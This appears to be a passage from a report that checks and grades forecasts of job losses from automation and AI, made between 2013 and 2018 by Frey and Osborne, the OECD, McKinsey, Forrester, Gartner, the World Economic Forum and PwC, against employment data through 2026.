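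They also trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them in the right order about 89% of the time. This shows only that the classifier had learned the researchers' opinions, and nobody could yet check whether those opinions were correct.

The classifier's estimates also replaced some of the researchers' own labels. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave the job a 94% probability of automation, which put more than 2 million people in the high-risk group.

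The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, recalculated it and found that 64% of US employees are at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%. They also doubted the researchers' labels, which marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable although O*NET's task list for that occupation includes interviewing staff and advising managers.

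The scores also contradict the theory behind them. Frey and Osborne argued that robots' clumsiness would protect jobs that need skilled hands, but in their results the high-risk occupations need more manual dexterity, on average, than the low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland traced this to the labels, which had no clear relation to dexterity.

### McKinsey's half and the OECD's 9%

McKinsey's economists, in *A Future That Works*, divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities. They rated each activity by the level it required of 18 abilities, such as recognising patterns, understanding language and moving around. They counted an activity as automatable if existing technology had reached the required level in every ability. Weighted by working time, about half of all activities were automatable. The ratings are proprietary, as the research group Epoch AI notes in a review of such methods,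 so outsiders cannot check them.

According to a later McKinsey summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages*, less than 5% of occupations could be fully automated. In about 60% of occupations, machines could do at least a third of the activities.

All of this describes technical potential, meaning the share of work that machines could do in principle, whatever the cost or speed of adoption. McKinsey separately forecast when machines would take over half of the activities, with a central date of 2055, give or take 20 years. Readers could easily confuse the two claims, or take "activities" to mean jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Nearly half of current jobs could be automated by 2055* (2017) contains the second mistake in its headline, although its first sentence correctly refers to work.

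The OECD's economists, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and calculated a new score for each worker. Only 9% of workers, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, scored above 70%.

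This lower figure has become the standard rebuttal to the 47%, but Coelli and Borland point out that the survey behind it sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covers a fixed list of tasks. That blurs real differences between occupations and pulls scores towards the middle, so fewer of them pass 70%. They think this explains most of the gap between 47% and 9%, and that the variety of work within an occupation explains much less. The 9% also relies on the same 70 labels as the 47%, so any mistakes in those labels affect both figures.

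### One occupation, three answers

Suppose a country employs 1,000 permit clerks. On average they spend 60% of their time typing applications into a database and checking for missing documents, which software can do. They spend the rest advising applicants at a counter and settling disputed cases with inspectors. A hundred of the clerks work in a back office and never meet an applicant.

| Method | What it counts | Answer |
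|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Everyone in an occupation that scores 70% or more | 1,000 jobs (100%) |
| OECD | Individual workers who score above 70% | 100 jobs (10%) |
| McKinsey | Working time that machines could take over | 60% of hours |

The Oxford researchers would probably have labelled permit clerks 0, because machines cannot do all of their tasks. But the classifier's only inputs are nine ratings, and permit clerks' ratings are much like those of file clerks, whom the researchers labelled 1.

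We can't tell from any of the three answers how many permit clerks will have jobs in ten years. The government could dismiss 600 of them, or keep them all and issue permits faster. If faster permits led more people to apply, it might even hire more clerks. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the real example of warehouses, where automation can lower prices and increase online orders, so the total number of workers may grow even while each building needs fewer.

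### What Congress heard

At the Joint Economic Committee's May 2016 hearing, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*, Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, said that one study had found nearly half of US jobs at risk of being lost "in the next couple of decades". She immediately added that other studies had predicted smaller and later effects.

Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, was less careful at the self-driving car hearing of February 2017. He spoke of "as many as 47 percent of American workers vulnerable to computerization" and called for education and training (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). He named no study and gave no date, so his listeners could not check the claim. But "vulnerable" described the finding fairly, and better than many headlines did. In June 2018 Fei-Fei Li cited McKinsey's work on automation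 to the House science subcommittees.

The witnesses in May 2016 made more cautious predictions than the estimates then in circulation. Harry Holzer, a Georgetown University economist and former chief economist at the Labor Department, told the committee in *The Effects of Automation on US Labor Markets and Policy* (2016) that fears of mass job loss had "historically been greatly overblown". He explained that higher productivity usually lowers prices, which leaves consumers with more to spend, and their spending creates jobs elsewhere. A century of fast productivity growth had caused no overall loss of jobs in the United States.

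Holzer thought the greater danger was to wages. Technology, trade and weaker unions had reduced the demand for less educated workers, and the real earnings of men with a high-school diploma or less had fallen by over 10% between 1979 and 2012. He wrote that dislocation could grow over the next few decades, but he saw little sign of it so far outside a few sectors. Productivity growth had also been slowing, and a wave of automation should have raised it.

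Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more inclined to think that the new technology was different, because machines had begun to understand speech and recognise subtle patterns. He expected the pressure on middle-class work to continue and perhaps get worse. But he told the committee that this was not the time to plan for an economy without jobs, since employers were adding more than 150,000 jobs a month.

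The third witness, Adam Keiper of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a think tank, talked about forecasting itself. Keiper (2016), in *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*, reminded members that a subcommittee had held hearings on automation in October 1955 and heard many of the same worries. He complained that people named jobs machines would take without discussing when. He also described a "chain of uncertainties" in which something we can imagine may not be possible, something possible may not happen, and something that does happen may not happen in the way we imagined.

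Keiper gave no numbers, but if each of the three links in his chain has an 80% chance of holding, the outcome as first imagined has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A forecaster who is fairly confident at every step should therefore be close to undecided about the result. The 47% deals only with the first link, so Keiper's was the most useful advice any of the three gave about it.

### Driving jobs

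In December 2016 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which quoted both the 9% and the 47%. White House economists also estimated, without giving a date, that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs. They multiplied the number of workers in each driving occupation by the share they thought was exposed. That share was 80% to 100% for heavy truck drivers but only 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, because they also look after the children.

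Frey and Osborne's scores for drivers were also high, at 79% for heavy trucks and 89% for taxis. Delivery drivers in light trucks scored 69%, just below the high-risk group, although the researchers had labelled them as automatable.

The number of driving jobs has since grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million heavy-truck drivers in 2010 and just over 2 million in 2024. Its count of taxi drivers and chauffeurs, including the self-employed, rose from about 230,000 in 2014 to about 370,000 in 2018 as ride-hailing spread. A later category, which also includes shuttle drivers, had roughly 400,000 workers in the mid-2020s. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several US cities, but there were far too few to reduce the national totals.

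Many public estimates of the threat to truckers were also too high from the start. Handel notes that some used a category of 3 million workers that includes drivers who also sell goods. There were 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers, and some of those, such as cement-truck drivers, never make the long motorway trips best suited to automation.

### Testing the scores against employment

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment changes in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether occupations with high scores had grown more slowly than the rest. They did not test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared. Frey and Osborne had not estimated that, and it would have been an unfair test after five years.

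High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% over the five years and the others by about 10.9%. Using the full scores instead of the cut-off, Coelli and Borland found that an occupation scored at 100% would have grown 6.6 percentage points less than one scored at 0%. Higher scores were therefore associated with slower growth, as predicted, but they accounted for only about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations.

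An older classification of jobs could explain even that small success. Since 2003 economists have sorted occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. Employment in routine mental work, mostly clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1% in the period, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took this into account, the effect of the Oxford scores fell to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An official in 2013 who wanted to know which jobs would do badly could have predicted this just as well with the ten-year-old classification alone.

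The most striking failure was the prediction for personal care aides. They scored 74% for risk of automation, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Holzer had told the committee that robots would be unable to do such work for "a long, long time".

Handel's test, published in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 2022, covers a longer period. He studied occupations that well-known writings on automation had named as examples of jobs at risk. If AI was speeding up job losses, those occupations should have done worse after 2008 than in the decade before. He compared their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018, and added the bureau's projections to 2029. He found little evidence that job loss had generally sped up. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that his study covered 11 at-risk occupations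 and that employment had risen in many of them.

Both tests are good evidence against the fears of 2013 to 2018, but they are weak evidence about the years since because they end before businesses had capable language models. Handel's projections to 2029 deserve particular caution because they were made before chatbots became common, and Frey and Osborne had argued that the bureau's projections lag behind technology.

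### Did Frey and Osborne predict job losses?

Frey and Osborne have replied to critics that they measured how exposed existing jobs were to automation and never forecast that the jobs would disappear. Much of their original wording supports them. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote, and they listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. Coelli and Borland accept the point, and in *Behind those headlines* (2019), a summary for general readers, they blame the headlines for turning a claim about feasibility into a forecast.

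Other sentences in the study do predict what will happen, and readers who took them as predictions were not mistaken. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, on which high-scoring occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected a first wave of automation to replace most workers in transport and logistics and most office support staff. After a pause, a second wave would reach creative and social work.

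The two waves may also be a product of the method. Coelli and Borland point out that the formula tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, and that the researchers had split their 70 labels almost evenly. The method was therefore likely to cluster occupations at each end, with few in between, regardless of what later happened to jobs.

The reply is right about the 47% figure but wrong about the timeline. The figure is a claim about potential, and the statement about transport and office workers is an outside prediction, so the table below lists them separately.

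### The ranking after language models

Language models reversed much of the order in which Frey and Osborne expected jobs to become exposed to automation. They gave writers and application developers a score of 4% and mathematicians 5%, because they expected originality to protect these jobs. Restaurant cooks scored 96% and dishwashers 77%. By 2026 AI systems were writing prose, software and mathematical proofs, and most kitchens still employed people to cook and wash dishes.

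Later exposure measures reflect the change. One described in Epoch AI's review, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least double the speed of doing it. Human raters judged every task of writers and mathematicians to be exposed, and no task of dishwashers or short-order cooks. Epoch AI found remarkably little agreement between the measures, except that those focused on AI rate managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures do.

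Frey and Osborne did well on routine work with text and numbers. They gave high scores to data entry keyers (99%), bookkeeping clerks (98%), technical writers (89%) and proofreaders (84%), and language models can now do much of the work in all four jobs. But the older idea that computers replace routine work would have picked out most of these jobs too. Their new claim was that creativity and social intelligence were the lasting barriers to automation, and for work done in text those barriers lasted about ten years.

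Their critics made a similar mistake. Coelli and Borland argued in 2019 that accountants were safe because interpreting financial information was usually regarded as beyond AI. Within a few years, language models could read a set of accounts and explain what was wrong with it. Accountants still have jobs, but this argument that they will keep them is now weaker.

Evidence of effects on employment was still modest in 2026. In August the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This finding applies to people at the start of their careers, not the whole workforce, and the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". In earlier work they had used software developers and customer service representatives as leading examples of exposed jobs. Frey and Osborne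 had given those occupations a 4% and 55% probability of automation, so neither was in the 47% they classed as high risk.

Call-centre employment has fallen across all ages. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak worldwide, which had followed more than a decade of growth. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is close to Holzer's 2016 warning, which was more about lower earnings than mass unemployment.

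### Grades

None of these claims earns points, because each had either no deadline or one after 2026. Frey and Osborne's prediction comes due in 2033, the end of their "decade or two". Their 47% figure is off track, since high-risk occupations as a group were still growing in 2018 and the largest driving occupation has grown since. If the deadline were the end of the first decade, the prediction would be a miss.

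Frey and Osborne also predicted that occupations needing high creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated within the same period. That prediction is on track, but only because no such occupation has disappeared. The technical obstacle they expected to prevent automation has largely gone.

McKinsey's midpoint date of 2055 may be too late. In 2023 its researchers moved it to about 2045 because of generative AI. The forecast counts as on track because adoption is rising quickly and even the early end of the original range, 2035, is nine years away.

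| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could take over 47% of US jobs | Frey and Osborne, quoted by Reps. Maloney and Pallone | 2013 | Potential claim | 2033 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| Computers will probably replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff | Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Outside prediction | 2033 | Not yet due; off track | Too early so far |
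| Highly creative occupations are unlikely to be automated | Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Lower bound | 2033 | Not yet due; on track | None so far |
| 9% of jobs are at high risk of automation | OECD | 2016 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Labour-market dislocation could grow over the next few decades | Holzer | 2016 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
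| Robots will be unable to do elder care and child care for a long time | Holzer | 2016 | Lower bound | None | Cannot be scored | None so far |
| Automated vehicles could threaten or change 2.2–3.1 million driving jobs | White House | 2016 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Existing technology could do about half of all work activities | McKinsey | 2017 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
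| Machines will have taken over half of work activities by about 2055 | McKinsey | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2055 | Not yet due; on track | Possibly too late |

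## Jobs lost and created by a set date

In August 2015 J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, complained that the most frightening estimates of automation had the vaguest dates, such as Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two". In Forrester's *Robots Won’t Steal All The Jobs*, he predicted that by 2025 automation would destroy 16% of US jobs and create the equivalent of 9%.

Between 2014 and 2018, four other organisations published job forecasts with target dates: Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology; the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting in Davos; PwC; and McKinsey. Most of the target dates have passed, but the forecasts are still hard to grade.

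### Two obstacles to checking them

No statistical office counts the jobs that AI destroys or creates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 20 million layoffs in an ordinary year but does not ask employers whether a machine took over the work. Many employers also shrink without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. New jobs are even harder to attribute to AI. A hospital might hire a nurse with the money it saves by using billing software, and nobody there would describe the nurse's job as a product of automation.

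The closest thing to a count of jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and records the reasons employers give for job cuts. According to HCAMag's *US could lose 10.4 million jobs to AI and automation*, employers cited AI for 54,836 announced US cuts in 2025, about 5% of the year's total, and for 71,825 since 2023. The count excludes unannounced cuts. It may also include some that employers would have made anyway but attributed to AI because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales.

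The pandemic also makes these forecasts hard to check, because it fell within most of the forecast periods. US employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, and employment did not return to its earlier level until mid-2022. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated that 114 million fewer people worldwide had work in 2020 than in 2019. Changes this large would hide an AI effect of half a million or even 5 million jobs. The fairest check on forecasts due in 2020 is therefore the trend up to the end of 2019. By 2025 US employment was well above its 2019 level, so forecasts for 2025 can be checked against that year's figures.

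Employment totals are also more useful for testing forecasts of job losses than forecasts of job gains. A strong rise in employment is evidence against a forecast of large net losses, but it does little to confirm a forecast that AI would add jobs, because employment normally rises with population and would probably have risen anyway.

### Forrester's 9.1 million, worked through

Gownder, in *Robots will transform, not replace, human work*, gives the totals behind Forrester's percentages:

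13.6 million jobs created − 22.7 million lost = −9.1 million

He took the main job categories in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures and used analysts' judgement to forecast how far automation would shrink each. He also assumed that driverless cars would begin to take off in 2020, which would speed up job losses in construction, production, office support and sales.

The 22.7 million jobs predicted to be lost are 16% of the 142 million on US payrolls in 2015. Gownder wrote that one new job would appear for every ten that automation destroyed, but his totals, 13.6 million created and 22.7 million lost, give six for every ten. A later Forrester summary, *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025*, repeats the 16% and 9% figures but gives 8.9 million new jobs instead of 13.6 million.

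A loss of 9.1 million jobs would have reduced US payrolls to about 133 million. In 2025 they were between 158 and 159 million, about 25 million higher than that.

Forrester could fairly object that it had forecast the effect of automation and not the total number of jobs. On this reading the claim is counterfactual:

J₀ = J₁ + 9.1 million

J₁ is the actual number of jobs in 2025, and J₀ is the number there would have been without the automation. With J₁ at 158.5 million, J₀ is 167.6 million.

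One check is whether there were enough workers to fill 9.1 million extra jobs. About 7.3 million Americans were unemployed in 2025, so hiring all of them would not have been enough. There was also no obvious reserve of people who had given up looking for work, since the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job had risen from about 77% in 2015 to nearly 81%.

Another way to test Forrester's forecast is to use a baseline from the time. In December 2015 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 160.3 million jobs for 2024, on a wider count that includes the self-employed. The actual figure was about 170 million. If Forrester was right, an economy without the automation would have exceeded the projection by nearly 19 million jobs instead of nearly 10 million. Immigration supplied many of the workers the bureau had not expected, but this does little to support Forrester's forecast, because those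 workers found jobs.

The predicted net loss was wrong in both direction and size. But we can learn almost nothing from these totals about how many jobs automation eliminated. The 22.7 million job losses Forrester predicted come to about 2.3 million a year, roughly a ninth of the usual number of US layoffs. Losses of that size could have gone unnoticed while other employers were hiring.

Forrester was partly right about which jobs would be lost. Office and administrative support, which it expected to change fastest, fell from about 22 million jobs in 2015 to just over 18 million in 2024, although some of the fall came from a new classification of occupations. Construction, also on its list, grew by nearly 2 million jobs.

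Forrester probably erred most in counting new jobs. Gownder looked for them mainly in work close to the machines, such as software, design, maintenance and training. The jobs that Holzer expected to follow from lower prices would appear in unrelated businesses, which makes them very hard to list in advance.

Josh Bernoff, a former colleague who had helped with the early stages of the research, warned readers at the time not to trust the 9.1 million figure. In *How a Forrester analyst thinks about the robots taking your job*, he argued that nobody could accurately predict a number ten years ahead and that the breakdown by job category was the useful part.

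Forrester also made a prediction for 2019, but it exists in three versions. Gownder wrote in one article that automation would change every job category by at least 25%, and in another that machines and self-service would take over 25% of all job tasks. Bernoff took it to mean that 25% of the jobs in each category would be completely different. The prediction cannot be scored because the versions differ and none includes a way to measure the outcome.

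In 2017 Forrester extended its forecast by two years, predicting a net loss of 9.8 million jobs by 2027. A few years later, Forrester's *Automation Will Take 11 Million US Jobs By 2032* predicted a net loss of less than 1.5 million.

### Gartner's third of all jobs

Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, made the boldest of these forecasts at a conference in October 2014. Barajas (2014), in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*, quotes his prediction that "one in three jobs will be converted to software, robots and smart machines". A third of US jobs alone would have been about 46 million.

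The claim became narrower under questioning. Channel Daily News (2014) reported Gartner's clarification that the predictions were more about a changing relationship between people and machines. The same article gave the deadline as 2015, about a year away. By February 2015, in Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), the forecast was that a third of existing knowledge-worker jobs would disappear by 2025. That forecast was also wrong, since US employment in management and professional occupations rose by more than 10 million over the decade. "Converted" might just mean "changed", but Sondergaard had added that digital businesses "require less labor", so his audience would have taken him to mean fewer jobs.

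Gartner's *Every Business Unit Becoming a Technology Startup* (2014) predicted that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer business process workers and digital business would increase digital jobs by 500%. The first forecast has no clear comparison group. The second means six times as many jobs, but US employment in computer and mathematical occupations grew by about 14% between 2014 and 2018.

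In 2015 Gartner also predicted that "robo-bosses" would supervise more than 3 million workers by 2018, and this was partly right. Uber reported 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, and its software assigned their trips, set their fares and collected their ratings. But Gartner's clients would have pictured employees managed by a machine, and Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors. Horses for Sources' *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, a post by the head of a rival research firm, mocks the prediction as a whopper, which gives it too little credit.

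Gartner's December 2017 press release, *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates*, predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million in 2020, and that it would create 2 million net new jobs in 2025. The release gives no country or method for these figures. In it, Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner research vice president, said that "calamitous warnings" of job losses usually confused AI with automation.

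The two forecasts are too far apart for this distinction to reconcile them. If AI eliminated 1.8 million jobs every year from 2014 to 2025, the total would be about 20 million, while a third of the world's jobs is roughly a billion. Gartner had a good reason to abandon its first forecast, since US employers had added nearly 8 million jobs between the two announcements and unemployment had fallen from 5.7% to 4.1%. But it didn't cite this or any other evidence. The critic at Horses for Sources, who had a commercial interest in embarrassing Gartner, searched the release for one real example of how the new jobs would arise and found none.

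Two less famous predictions in the release were better. Gartner expected retailers to fail in any attempt to replace sales staff with AI before the end of 2022. They did, although the number of shop assistants fell for other reasons, including online shopping. Gartner also predicted that by 2022 one in five workers with mostly non-routine tasks would rely on AI. This had probably happened by then if software that sorts email counts, and that was one of Gartner's own examples. If relying on AI means using AI tools regularly, the prediction came true late, with a delay factor of about 1.5. The polling firm Gallup found that about 15% of American white-collar workers used such tools regularly in 2024 and 27% in 2025. The grade is partial.

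### The World Economic Forum's two surveys

The Forum's forecast also changed from a net loss of jobs to a net gain, but the Forum published its methods, so we can see where the change came from.

For World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), human resources chiefs and other executives at 371 companies estimated how employment in different occupations would change by 2020. The Forum multiplied the expected percentage for each group of occupations by the number of people doing that work in 15 economies. For example, the companies expected office and administrative work to shrink by 4.91%. It employed 96.9 million people, so the loss is

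0.0491 × 96.9 million ≈ 4.8 million jobs

which is two-thirds of the forecast total of 7.1 million. Subtracting 2 million expected new jobs leaves a net loss of 5.1 million.

The companies employed less than 1% of the 1.86 billion workers in those economies, and the Forum had no comparable occupational figures for China, which has 770 million of those workers. Large multinationals also employ few carers, which biased the method towards predicting a loss of jobs. The Forum acknowledged that its survey had little information on personal care and that jobs there might grow.

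Few of the predicted 5.1 million net job losses had much to do with AI. Only 7% of respondents rated it a top driver of change, and the World Economic Forum concluded that they did not expect it to have a widespread effect on employment by 2020. That expectation was correct, and more sober than most predictions of the time. The losses were expected to come from a mix of forces, including the mobile internet, political instability and climate change. The report says that current trends "could lead" to these losses, whereas the Forum's press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), says that the Fourth Industrial Revolution "will transform" labour markets and presents the net loss as a result.

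According to IT-Online's list of results by country, the Forum expected net gains in only five of the 15 economies, including the United States, with 1.37 jobs created for each one lost, and Britain, with 2.91. Employment grew in both up to 2019. But it also grew in Germany and Japan, where the Forum expected net losses, and was still higher there in the pandemic year of 2020 than in 2015. The forecast of a net loss counts as a miss. World employment did fall in 2020, by more than 20 times the forecast amount, but because of a pandemic the Forum had not foreseen.

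The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) asked different questions from the Forum's report two years earlier. It draws on 313 companies with 15 million employees. The companies' answers implied that 0.98 million jobs would be lost and 1.74 million created by 2022. The Forum scaled these figures up to the employees of large firms worldwide, giving 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created. Both totals are about 76 times the original figures, so the Forum treated the 15 million employees as a sample of roughly 1.2 billion.

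The net gain of 58 million depends heavily on how the answers are combined. The companies expected declining roles to fall from 31% to 21% of their workforce and new roles to rise from 16% to 27%. Applying these shares directly to 15 million people gives a net gain a fifth as large as the one the Forum used. More companies expected automation to reduce their workforce (50%) than to expand it (28%).

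The World Economic Forum had new data in 2018, but its two surveys covered different companies and countries, used different questions and applied the answers to different populations. The change from a net loss of 5.1 million jobs to a net gain of 58 million is therefore not evidence that the outlook had improved. The Forum asked readers to treat the new estimates with caution, but the headline of its press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), states the net gain without qualification.

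In the 2018 survey, 36% of companies thought they were likely to adopt quantum computing by 2022, and 23% expected to adopt humanoid robots. These answers are another reason to doubt the respondents. Human resources executives know whom they plan to hire next year, but many seem to have been guessing about technology.

The Forum's later surveys of employers contradicted two forecasts about the share of work done by machines. In 2018 companies estimated that machines accounted for 29% of working hours and expected 42% by 2022. The press release forecast that machines would do more than half of all current tasks by 2025. In the survey for the 2023 edition, employers put the share at 34%, a rise of 5 points instead of the expected 13. For the 2025 edition, they said that machines did 22% of tasks mostly alone and shared another 30% with people.

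The table below separates the parts of the five forecasts that have come due.

| Forecast | Sign of the net change | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2014: a third of jobs by 2025 | Wrong, if read as a net loss | Far too high | Too early |
| Forrester, 2015: 9.1 million fewer US jobs by 2025 | Wrong | Too high | Too early, if it happens at all |
| Forum, 2016: 5.1 million fewer jobs by 2020 | Wrong up to 2019 | Too high up to 2019 | Hidden by the pandemic |
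| Gartner, 2017: 0.5 million more jobs in 2020, 2 million in 2025 | Fits total employment in 2025, but so would no effect | Not measurable | Hidden by the pandemic |
| Forum, 2018: 58 million more jobs by 2022 | Fits total employment, but so would no effect | Not measurable | Not measurable |

### PwC's three waves and McKinsey's range

PwC and McKinsey modelled what machines could do and then estimated when. PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, published in February 2018, uses OECD data on the tasks of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries and builds on Frey and Osborne's work. PwC estimated that about 3% of jobs would be at high risk of automation by the early 2020s, 20% by the late 2020s and 30% by the mid-2030s. For the United States the figures were 5%, 26% and 38%, and for Britain 2%, 20% and 30%.

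As PwC acknowledged, these are estimates of technical potential, so employment figures cannot show whether 3% was right. PwC's firmer prediction was that new jobs would broadly offset the losses and that mass unemployment would not follow by the 2030s. Its reasoning was much the same as Holzer's.

PwC also put the changes in a sensible order. It expected automation of simple calculation and data analysis first, then clerical work and decision support in the late 2020s, and large-scale driverless transport only in the 2030s. It even expected less need for many programming languages in the late 2020s. Forrester assumed driverless cars would take off in 2020, which alone would make its predicted job losses come too soon.

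McKinsey's forecast became famous in a distorted form that left out the lower half of its range. FEI Daily's *Five Things You Should Read* (2017) gives the usual version, that automation could displace between 400 million and 800 million people by 2030. McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which a California state oversight agency received as testimony, gives a range of 10 million to 800 million, with 400 million as the midpoint.

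McKinsey modelled more than 800 occupations and varied the speed at which businesses in 46 countries would adopt the technology. It wrote that its intent was "not to forecast". It estimated that rising incomes, ageing populations and investment could create demand for 555 million to 890 million workers, more than enough to offset the midpoint of its estimated job losses. Its main concern was that 75 million to 375 million people might have to switch to a different kind of occupation.

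Even the midpoint is less dramatic than it sounds. It means that machines would take over 15% of current working hours between 2016 and 2030. Producing the same output with 15% fewer hours over 14 years requires productivity growth of

(1 / 0.85)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% a year. US output per hour has recently grown by about 2% a year without mass unemployment. McKinsey's "displacement" at that speed is close to what economists usually call technical progress, spread over 2.66 billion workers so that it looks enormous. With a range that starts near zero and no count of displaced workers, almost any outcome in 2030 would fit.

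### Evidence from 2026

Hiring data from 2026 are the best guide to the forecasts whose target dates have not yet passed. Axios reported in November that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from hires that employers never made, so it does not appear in layoff counts.

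AI is a possible cause, but high interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could produce the same pattern. Even if AI caused all of it, 1.5 million is less than a sixth of the net job loss that Forrester forecast for 2027, and overall employment was still rising.

The evidence on young workers is similarly mixed. The Stanford finding on 22- to 25-year-olds is the strongest sign of an effect. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause there. If AI is the cause in the United States and France, it is reducing hiring into some occupations before it displaces many people who already work in them,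 a pattern that none of the job counts from 2014 to 2018 described.

The firms have become more cautious. In January 2026, Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* forecast that 6% of jobs, or 10.4 million, would be lost by 2030, and called widespread replacement unlikely unless productivity growth accelerated greatly. ITPro reported that Gartner also expected no "jobs apocalypse", but thought that from 2028 employers would redesign, reconfigure or merge some 32 million jobs a year. That forecast will be even harder to check than the one about a third of all jobs, because almost any job changes a little in a year.

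### Grades

No statistic can test the net job gains that Gartner and the Forum predicted, so those forecasts can't be scored. The Forum's two forecasts about machines' share of work are listed separately, though they reflect a single mistake. PwC's prediction of a broadly neutral effect on jobs is on track, but PwC expected most of the automation to come in years that are still ahead.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
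|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, robots and smart machines will take one job in three | Gartner | 2014 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| Digital jobs will increase by 500% | Gartner | 2014 | Outside prediction | 2018 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| Digital businesses will need 50% fewer business process workers | Gartner | 2014 | Outside prediction | 2018 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
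| "Robo-bosses" will supervise more than 3 million workers | Gartner | 2015 | Outside prediction | 2018 | Partial (0.5) | None in number; narrower in form |
| Automation will cause a net loss of 9.1 million US jobs | Forrester | 2015 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| Automation will take over or change 25% of tasks or jobs | Forrester | 2015 | Outside prediction | 2019 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
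| Disruption will cause a net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | World Economic Forum | 2016 | Outside prediction in the press release; potential claim in the report | 2020 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| AI will not have a widespread effect on employment by 2020 | World Economic Forum | 2016 | Lower bound | 2020 | Hit (1) | None |
| Automation will cause a net loss of 9.8 million US jobs | Forrester | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2027 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
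| AI will create 0.5 million more jobs than it eliminates in 2020, and 2 million net new jobs in 2025 | Gartner | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2020 and 2025 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| One in five workers with mostly non-routine tasks will rely on AI | Gartner | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2022 | Partial (0.5) | Too early; delay factor about 1.5 on a strict reading |
| Retailers will not succeed in replacing sales staff with AI | Gartner | 2017 | Lower bound | 2022 | Hit (1) | None |
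| Automation could displace 400–800 million workers | McKinsey, as usually quoted | 2017 | Potential claim | 2030 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| 3% of jobs will be at high risk by the early 2020s, 20% by the late 2020s and 30% by the mid-2030s | PwC | 2018 | Potential claim | Early 2020s to mid-2030s | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| New jobs will broadly offset losses, without mass technological unemployment | PwC | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2030s | Not yet due; on track | None so far |
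| 75 million jobs may disappear and 133 million may emerge | World Economic Forum | 2018 | Outside prediction in the press release; potential claim in the report | 2022 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
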